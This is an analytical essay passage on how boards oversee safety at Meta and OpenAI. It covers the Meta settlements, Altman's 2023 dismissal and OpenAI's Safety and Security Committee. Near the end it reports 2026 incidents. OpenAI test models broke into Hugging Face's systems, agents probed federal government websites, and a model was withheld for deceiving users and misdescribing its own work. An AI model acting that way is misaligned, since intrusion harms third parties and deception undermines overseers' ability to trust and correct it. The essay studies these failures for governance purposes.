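A suit over Facebook users' data came closer than any other to revealing how Meta's board works. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users, and political consultants misused it during Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Karen Sbriglio, a shareholder, filed the first derivative complaint on April 25, 2018, PPC Land reported. The defendants eventually included Zuckerberg, the former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg, and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, according to *$190M Settlement Secured in Case Against Meta*, an announcement by Scott+Scott, one of the law firms that brought the suit.

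The shareholders argued that the directors had breached their oversight duty by failing to stop repeated violations of users' privacy. They also argued that the board had agreed to overpay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in a $5 billion settlement, in return for the agency not holding Zuckerberg personally liable. Insurance Journal reported that they sought at least $7 billion in damages.

The FTC claim raised a problem specific to companies with a controlling shareholder. When a regulator is considering action against both a company and its founder, the directors must decide how much of the company's money to spend on a deal that covers both. At Meta, the founder also decides whether those directors keep their seats. The directors might still have had good reasons for the deal, since a long legal fight over Zuckerberg's conduct would have hurt the company too. A trial could have shown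 which reasons they discussed at the time.

The trial began in Delaware on July 16, 2025, and was the first on a claim under the Caremark test, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The two sides settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg testified. The amount, $190 million, was secret until a court filing in November, and the court approved the settlement in 2026. The money came from the directors' insurance, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*. Meta also agreed to strengthen its privacy oversight and whistleblower protections.

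The settlement was large for a derivative suit but came to less than 3% of what the shareholders had sought. In 2025, Meta took in the settlement amount in revenue about every eight hours. Because insurers paid, the settlement gave the directors little financial reason to stand up to Zuckerberg.

The FTC has probably done more than the shareholders to reduce Zuckerberg's influence over privacy. Its order requires Meta to run a privacy program that an outside assessor reviews every two years. Members of the audit and privacy committee must meet the order's own standard of independence, and only the independent nominating committee can recommend appointing or removing them.

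### The child-safety trials

In 2026 juries and state officials directly addressed the harm to teenagers. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that a New Mexico jury found against Meta on March 24. The next day, it reported, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child.

The woman in the Los Angeles case had joined Instagram at age nine and said its beauty filters contributed to her body dysmorphia, a distorted view of her own appearance, according to Fortune (2026). TikTok and Snapchat faced similar claims and settled before the trial. The jury awarded her $6 million, and the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict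 that found it to blame* (2026).

The sum was trivial for Meta, but thousands of similar verdicts would be costly. Social media companies had long relied on Section 230, a federal law that gives websites some protection from liability for what users post. In April the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that the law does not automatically protect a company from claims about how it designed its product, so the state could continue its case against Meta.

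The states' federal trial opened in Oakland, California, on August 18. The two sides announced a settlement on August 26, when Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun testifying and Zuckerberg was still expected to testify. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the settlement resolved claims by 47 states. The judge approved the agreement with the 29 states in her case the same day but raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

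Meta will pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years. It must also change Facebook and Instagram for users under 18, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The main changes are:

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift;
- a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., which again only a parent can lift;
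- no notifications by default at night or during school hours;
- no display of the number of likes or reactions;
- no filters that imitate cosmetic procedures;
- the option of a feed that does not use an algorithm to personalize what they see.

Meta must also improve how it identifies children and remove users under 13. An independent auditor will have broad access to Meta's information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Meta has four to six months to introduce most of the protections for teenagers and a year to introduce the age checks, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026). CyberInsider reports that most of the terms last ten years, but the time limit and the night block initially last five.

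The ban on cosmetic filters is close to what Stewart proposed in November 2019, although it covers only minors. Zuckerberg could have imposed such a ban by replying to an email, but it instead took almost seven years, a nationwide investigation and a federal trial. The directors must have known about a settlement of this size and may have pressed for it, but their discussions are not public.

Spread evenly over ten years, the $17 billion would be about 2% of Meta's 2025 operating profit each year. The limits on use may cost more, because Meta earns its money by showing advertisements to people while they use its apps. If other social media companies accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

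This condition reflects a problem for any board in the industry. Teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open TikTok, so a company that restricts itself may lose users without making them much safer. Meta (2026) made the same point in its statement on the settlement and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the measures. The argument is much weaker for beauty filters, since few teenagers are likely to leave Instagram over a missing photo effect.

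Meta's legal trouble continued after the settlement, because New Mexico, Florida and Texas were not among the 47 states. In October Meta was facing an order to pay $25 billion, more than the 47 states are due to receive together, after a New Mexico jury found that it had misled consumers about privacy, according to Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers*. Later that month Meta settled with another teenager mid-trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The teenager had accused the company of designing Instagram and Facebook to be addictive.

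### The Oversight Board

Meta also has an Oversight Board, which people easily confuse with its board of directors. Meta set it up in 2020 as a panel of outside experts on subjects such as free speech and human rights. The panel hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove particular posts or leave them up. Meta has promised to carry out the panel's rulings on individual posts, but can reject its broader policy advice.

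The Oversight Board has no legal authority over Meta. It cannot dismiss an executive, change a feature such as the beauty filters, or delay a launch. Its members can and do criticize the company in public. In April 2025 they rebuked Meta for rolling back major content policies "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", as NorthStar recalled in its shareholder proposal, but they did so after Meta had already announced the new policies. A directors' committee with the power to approve such changes in advance could have insisted on a review first.

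### Does founder control pay for safety?

Meta's directors defend the dual-class structure by saying that it lets them and management "focus on the long term". The same argument applies to safety. An ordinary chief executive who cut teenagers' time on Instagram might face falling profits, angry investors and a campaign to replace the board. Zuckerberg could accept the loss and wait for parents' trust to increase profits later. No group of shareholders could stop him from spending as much as he thought necessary to reduce a danger.

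Zuckerberg has used this freedom to spend on long-term projects. Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, accounted for 18% of Meta's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. According to NorthStar, Meta's market value fell by $214 billion in October 2025 because investors were alarmed by its AI spending. At the annual meeting seven months later, Zuckerberg still presented AI as the source of Meta's main opportunities.

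There is much less evidence that founder control has helped safety. Meta's best example is Teen Accounts, which it introduced in 2024 to give teenagers automatic protections and their parents more control. The change was substantial but came a year after dozens of states sued, so it may owe more to the lawsuits than to a founder's patience. In 2021, before the states sued, Clegg could not get the well-being staff he asked for, and investors do not seem to have been the reason.

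The lawsuits cannot show whether a social media company with equal voting rights would have behaved better, because founders also hold special voting shares at most of Meta's closest American rivals, including Snap and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Merck and Boeing had no such shares, and their directors still accepted management's reassurances for too long. Meta's directors could have asked for research on the filters, or recommended a ban for minors, without threatening to remove Zuckerberg. He might well have agreed, since a chief executive who expects to run a company for decades has reason to avoid a $17 billion settlement. But if he had refused, the directors could not have overruled him for long.

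## OpenAI in 2023: a nonprofit board dismisses the chief executive

OpenAI's parent was a nonprofit with no shareholders, and a simple majority of its directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. He had no shareholder votes to protect him, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Four directors voted to dismiss Altman because they no longer trusted what he told them, and they announced the decision on November 17, 2023. By November 21 they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four gave up their seats.

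Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival AI company, accused Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. The witnesses testified under oath, but few were neutral. Altman was a defendant, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, now runs a competing company. Shivon Zilis, a former director, works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

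### A board that owed investors nothing

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a better-than-human form of AI, benefits all of humanity. Musk gave $38 million in its early years, but the computing power it needed cost far more. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company that could take investors' money. Altman argued at the trial that this was the only way to raise enough, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

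Microsoft became OpenAI's main backer. It invested $1 billion at first and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. In return, it was entitled to a share of future profits, up to 100 times its initial investment, but it got no seat on the nonprofit's board.

The nonprofit controlled the for-profit company through a subsidiary. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes the operating agreement's advice to investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The board could also decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, which would end Microsoft's licenses to the technology.

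Not For Private Gain, an open letter by critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, pointed out that the directors had a legally enforceable duty to put the charitable mission above everything else. Unlike Merck's directors, who would have had to justify an early withdrawal of Vioxx to shareholders, they could have given up any amount of profit for safety without breaking a duty to anyone. But the company they oversaw depended on investors to pay for its next model. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the former chief scientist, testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

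By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and the president, Greg Brockman, worked at OpenAI. The three independent directors, who held no equity in the company, were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. With Sutskever's vote, the independent directors would have a majority.

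### ChatGPT, GPT-4 Turbo and the test in India

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board in advance. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", according to the courtroom log by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). But Zilis, a director at the time, said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern".

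Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, later replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. That fairly addresses the question of danger, and most boards never hear about minor launches. It does not address Toner's broader complaint that the silence was typical and showed Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

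A dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, was more directly about safety. OpenAI had an internal Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. Its members were staff, not directors, and it had none of the board of directors' legal powers. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no, according to Dupré's *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman* (2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that Kwon's account and Altman's were "not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

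It is less clear whether the model skipped the review. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released it without the review. But TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, a weaker source, says Murati made sure the model went through it. Sutskever, who reported the matter to the independent directors, testified that he did not know whether it had been reviewed. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, was asked to assume the lawyer's version was true. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra.

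The directors were also troubled by a test of GPT-4 in India, in which Microsoft gave users the model before the Deployment Safety Board had approved it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the episode as one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. In a 2024 interview, Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If so, the directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

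### Fifty-two pages of screenshots

The move against Altman began when Sutskever told Toner about his concerns. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, records that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had been waiting until most of the board was not "obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after a series of departures.

The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought they should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo by disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

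Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever had not asked Kwon about the GPT-4 Turbo dispute. A passage on how Altman had left an earlier job relied on what Murati said another executive had told her. The memo suggested people the directors might interview, but Sutskever could not recall the directors discussing whether to do so. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

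Toner also had a personal conflict with Altman. In October 2023 she had published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with that of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. She said Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. McCauley testified that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley thought Toner should leave. Sutskever had found the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported removing Toner. Altman's defenders could therefore see his dismissal as self-protection, though Toner said the directors were already seriously discussing firing him by then (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

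### Five days in November

The four directors voted on November 16 to dismiss Altman, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. The next day, they announced that he was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). The statement gave no examples. The directors made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. They expected Brockman to stay at the company, but he decided to leave with Altman.

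Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before the public did, according to Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he asked the directors for specifics but got no clear answers. By Saturday he had Microsoft's lawyers preparing papers to create a new company for Altman's team, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. McCauley testified that the directors were hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

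That weekend, according to Sutskever's testimony, the board and Anthropic discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He opposed it but recalled the other directors being much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

In a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

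By Monday, November 20, the directors had replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and others from OpenAI to run a new research unit. More than 750 employees, nearly the entire company, signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman. Sutskever, who had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal, signed it too. He later said he had changed sides to save the company from destruction.

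On Tuesday the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Taylor became chair of a new board that also included Summers and D'Angelo. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who stayed. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Altman did not immediately get his board seat back. He told staff that "we didn't lose a single employee", according to OpenAI.

### Was it about safety?

The directors who dismissed Altman did not describe the decision as a response to a dangerous product. A few weeks after the dismissal, Toner said it was about trust and not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). At the trial she attributed it to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause. McCauley listed similar concerns but connected them to safety. She testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them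 at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

Altman denied the central charge. "I was not trying to deceive the Board," he testified, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He said he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings, and he accepted that there had been a breakdown of trust and a "big difference of opinion". He also called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

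The new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the events. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of witnesses and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

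OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning. Merck's board, by contrast, published the Martin report on Vioxx. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the OpenAI review, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Zilis testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Still, the review's main finding is more credible because it agrees with what Toner herself had said.

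On May 18, 2026, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Both of his claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, were outside the legal time limit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The jurors did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and did not need to decide whether Altman had misled his directors. Musk said he would appeal.

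The dismissal is best understood as an attempt to restore the board's ability to oversee safety, and it did not itself stop or change any product. If directors cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about whether a model needs a safety review, they have no good way to decide whether to release it. But the board seems to have gone almost directly from learning of a problem to replacing the chief executive, the most severe step it could take. The testimony does not describe the directors delaying a model, hiring an outsider to examine the Deployment Safety Board's work, or requiring that its decisions come to them in writing. Any of these steps would have given them better information without giving employees much reason to revolt.

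### Why the dismissal did not last

The directors' legal power worked as intended. Four of the six voted to remove Altman, no judge overturned the decision, and he could not return without the board's consent. The directors gave in and let him return because almost all of the company's employees were about to leave.

Most of what made OpenAI valuable could go elsewhere. Its researchers could resign, and Microsoft, which supplied much of its money and computing power, was offering to hire them. Nadella said in an interview around that time that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". He said at the trial that he meant the technology, and that Microsoft would have kept its position in AI if OpenAI had collapsed. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but its offer made the employees' threat to resign believable.

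In most industries, a dismissed chief executive has no such option. If Boeing's engineers had threatened to follow Dennis Muilenburg in 2019, they would have had to leave behind the factories, the certified designs and thousands of orders. The closest parallel is at Blue Bell, where the board gave way when Paul Kruse threatened to resign, even though he would have left alone.

The structure kept investors' money from influencing the independent directors, but it did not remove the financial interest of employees, who held stakes in the for-profit company. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $50 million. Employees with stakes that large had a strong reason to want OpenAI to survive, and by Monday the surest way to save it was to bring Altman back. Money does not explain the whole revolt, since many of them admired Altman, and Sutskever testified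 that he had not been worried about losing his own stake.

Nobody knows how many of the employees who threatened to leave would have done so. Signing a letter is easy when nearly all of one's colleagues have signed, and Microsoft might have struggled to absorb more than 750 people while its $13 billion investment collapsed. But if the board had treated the threat as empty and been wrong, it could not have undone the damage.

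Toner's remark about destroying the company makes more sense in this light. A nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to its mission, so in principle they could let the company collapse if that served humanity better. A board prepared to do so would also be much harder to threaten. But in November 2023, collapse would probably have done little for safety, because the same researchers would have built similar models at Microsoft without a nonprofit board above them. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would fit its mission, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

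### Did the directors lose through poor preparation?

Another explanation is that the board had a defensible case but handled it badly. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience, and Nadella called it "amateur city".

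Murati's behavior is the best evidence for this view. Her screenshots had supplied much of the case against Altman, and the directors had chosen her to run the company. Yet she testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said the board's process was not one that "could be trusted". The directors evidently had not made sure before the vote that their main source would support them publicly. Within days they also lost the support of Sutskever, who had written the memo.

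The directors' public silence made matters worse. Employees heard that Altman had not been candid, but not what he had said or to whom, while Altman and Brockman could give their own version by phone. If the directors had disclosed that Altman and the general counsel gave conflicting accounts of a safety review, some employees might have hesitated before signing the letter.

The directors had reason to keep their discussions secret before the vote. Sutskever believed that Altman would stop them if he found out, and he could easily have found out if the board had told Microsoft or senior staff. This is a much weaker explanation for the directors' silence after the vote, when giving their reasons would have put little at risk except perhaps the confidentiality of the people who had given them evidence.

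Better preparation would have improved the board's chances, but might not have been enough. Microsoft had billions of dollars at risk and a good working relationship with Altman, and it would probably have offered him a job anyway. Preparation mattered because OpenAI's employees could leave for a well-funded rival project, so the directors had to persuade them, and they had barely tried. Boeing's board also handled Muilenburg's dismissal poorly, but the company kept running and he did not come back.

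Toner and McCauley concluded in a 2024 article that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Their experience supports this, but less conclusively than they suggest, because the board's mistakes make it hard to tell how much a better-run attempt would have achieved.

When the review ended in March 2024, Altman rejoined the board, along with three new outside directors who had run or advised large organizations. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined the board that August, testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. The board also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and created new committees. With the hotline, directors might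 have learned sooner of a dispute like the one over GPT-4 Turbo, but employees could still have left together if the board had dismissed Altman again.

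## OpenAI since 2025: a safety committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's directors took the most severe step open to a board in 2023 when they dismissed Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within five days. The board has since gained a narrower power over individual products through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a small group of directors that can require safety measures for an AI model, including halting its release. In May 2026 the committee's chair, the AI safety researcher Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally asked for delays twice.

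There is no record of the boards at Blue Bell, Merck, Boeing or Meta holding back a product before it reached customers. But Kolter's account was brief, and he gave it before the events that tested OpenAI most. Between July and October 2026 the company stopped or delayed work on several models, and there is little record of the committee's part in those decisions.

### How the nonprofit kept control

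In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its for-profit company. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have become a separate charity working on health care, education and science, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain is a coalition that campaigned against the plan.

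State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI, a Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters in California, needed to satisfy officials in both states. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, who holds that office, opened a review in October 2024 and hired financial advisers to examine the terms. She and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge. A year later they let a revised plan go ahead in return for about 20 commitments.

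OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake then worth $130 billion. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest, CalMatters reported. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the right to appoint its directors. This right matters because a 26% stake would not normally be enough to choose a board. Meta's founder also keeps control through a special class of shares.

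### The clauses on safety

OpenAI and Bonta's office signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on October 27, and Jennings obtained nearly identical commitments. Several clauses deal with dangerous products:

- The Foundation's board has "the sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must "consider only the Mission", which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".
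- The SSC belongs to the Foundation, not the company, and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The SSC's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive.

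The rule that only the mission counts is much stricter than the balancing that public benefit corporation law ordinarily requires of directors. OpenAI's corporate charter forbids a director from opposing a delay because the company would lose a funding round. State attorneys general can enforce the commitments, and disputes over the California agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court.

A weakness of the rule is that directors can restate almost any commercial argument as one about the mission. They could say that OpenAI must release a model soon to keep a less careful company from getting ahead, or that the revenue will pay for safety research. Such arguments may sometimes be right. The rule stops directors from openly trading safety for profit, but it does little to restrain those who sincerely believe that anything that helps OpenAI also helps humanity.

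Critics have also noticed that OpenAI's latest tax filing left "safely" out of its mission statement, though every earlier filing had included it, according to Fortune (2026). This probably did not change the directors' legal duties, because the California agreement refers to the mission stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the one in its tax filings. Jennings's office described the mission in the certificate as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI.

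Outsiders can't tell exactly which decisions need the SSC's approval, because the agreement relies on two documents that aren't public. One is a resolution that the nonprofit's directors signed in September 2024, and the other is a contract between the Foundation and the company. Under the agreement, the committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", which suggests that it can intervene while a model is still in training. But the only drastic measure the agreement names is halting a release. The distinction between development and release became important in 2026, when the trouble came from models that OpenAI had not yet released.

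The Foundation's board could also give up control by relinquishing the Class N shares. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain (2026) asked it to confirm that the SSC's rights would survive the listing. The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a material cut in the Class N rights. That would give Bonta time to go to court, but the agreement does not give him a veto.

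### Two formal requests for delay

OpenAI's board created the SSC in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of the four directors who led it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. The September 2024 resolution gave the committee authority of its own. Around the same time, OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of a new model, o1, and would receive regular reports on later models. By September 2026 the committee had only part-time directors, according to Not For Private Gain, so Altman was no longer a member.

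Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards for each powerful model. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC then oversees those decisions.

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had many other times asked for more information before its final review, and that this "wound up actually causing a delay" as well. He added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

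Outsiders do not know which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why. Some or all of the delays may have happened before the October 2025 agreements, since the committee had held its powers for a year by then. There is also no public evidence of whether OpenAI changed the models during the delays or released them later unchanged.

Kolter was under oath but not neutral, since evidence that OpenAI's directors had held back releases helped its defense against Musk. He is unlikely to have invented the delays, because other directors and many employees would have known that he was lying. The absence of pushback is harder to interpret. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that had little effect on the company. The testimony is consistent with holding back a minor model for a week or the company's main product for six months.

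Requests for data caused delays, even though asking for more evidence is one of the mildest steps a board can take. If Merck's directors had asked for a placebo trial of Vioxx, the drug would have stayed on sale while they waited for the results. But if OpenAI can't release a model until the SSC finishes its review, the committee can hold the model back just by asking for more data. The FDA had the same advantage over Clovis. Asking for another test is also much easier for a part-time director than voting against a launch.

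### Who stopped what in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On June 27, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were behind the break-in, and did so only after Hugging Face had reported it publicly.

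Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, the committee was in the same position as Boeing's board before the first MAX crash, with authority over a danger it did not know about. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation, the clearest public reference to its role in any of the year's incidents.

The company also announced a series of pauses and delays between July and September.

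| Announced in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or delayed | Who announced it | The SSC's recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 20 | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | The company | None known |
| August 7 | Some internal work on Astra, a forthcoming model | The company | None |
| August 18 | Two weeks of training on its latest models; its largest planned training run | The company; Altman commented publicly | None |
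| Late September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | The company | None known |
| September 28 | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | None |

During limited use by staff, the long-running model failed in ways that OpenAI's usual tests had not caught, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access in July and used the failures to design new tests.

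In August OpenAI became worried about Astra's hacking ability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, at which a model can attack well-defended systems without human help. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The largest planned run was still on hold.

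Altman wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two August posts attribute the decisions to "we", and neither mentions the SSC. Under the second, staff can also stop work themselves. If automated monitoring raises a serious alarm and the safety, security and research teams can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This arrangement makes sense because a committee of part-time directors could never act that quickly. The SSC could still check afterward whether staff had paused work when they should have, which would be useful because in June they had not.

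OpenAI resumed the largest training run on August 28 and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. By then it had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The SSC's approval right should cover a release like this one, but how the committee handled it does not seem to be public.

The next pause followed more misbehavior by OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it lasted from September 20 to October 1 and came after a research model gained limited internet access. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story published by KQED, places the decision a few hours after OpenAI disclosed on Friday, September 25, that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI announced the pause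 several days after starting it. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, but did not publicly name the people who would judge that.

### The cancelled release

OpenAI canceled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety tests. It was more deceptive than the previous version and sometimes described its own work inaccurately (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorized and for telling them what it had done.

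News organizations disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or only postponed it. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI delayed it because its researchers had concerns. Stanciuc, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI would not release the model and would work on making its next ones safer. Either way, the company gave up a planned launch without any regulator ordering it to.

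Neither report mentions the SSC. The simplest explanation is that researchers found a problem and executives agreed with them, so the directors had nothing to overrule. The committee may still have had some unreported influence, for instance if executives withdrew the model because they expected the committee to object. But OpenAI had an obvious reason to report any such influence, since critics were then questioning whether the committee did anything.

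Outside pressure probably played some part. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and OpenAI had recently had to explain the behavior of its agents on government websites. But it also came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to withdraw a product that developers were expecting, so a company that cared only about publicity might have waited a few days.

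OpenAI's management stopped several projects at considerable cost before anyone outside forced it to, whereas Boeing's lobbied to keep the MAX flying after two crashes. That is encouraging about OpenAI's managers but provides little evidence about its board, because the SSC exists for cases where executives want to release a model and directors do not. No such disagreement from 2026 has become public.

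### The critics' case

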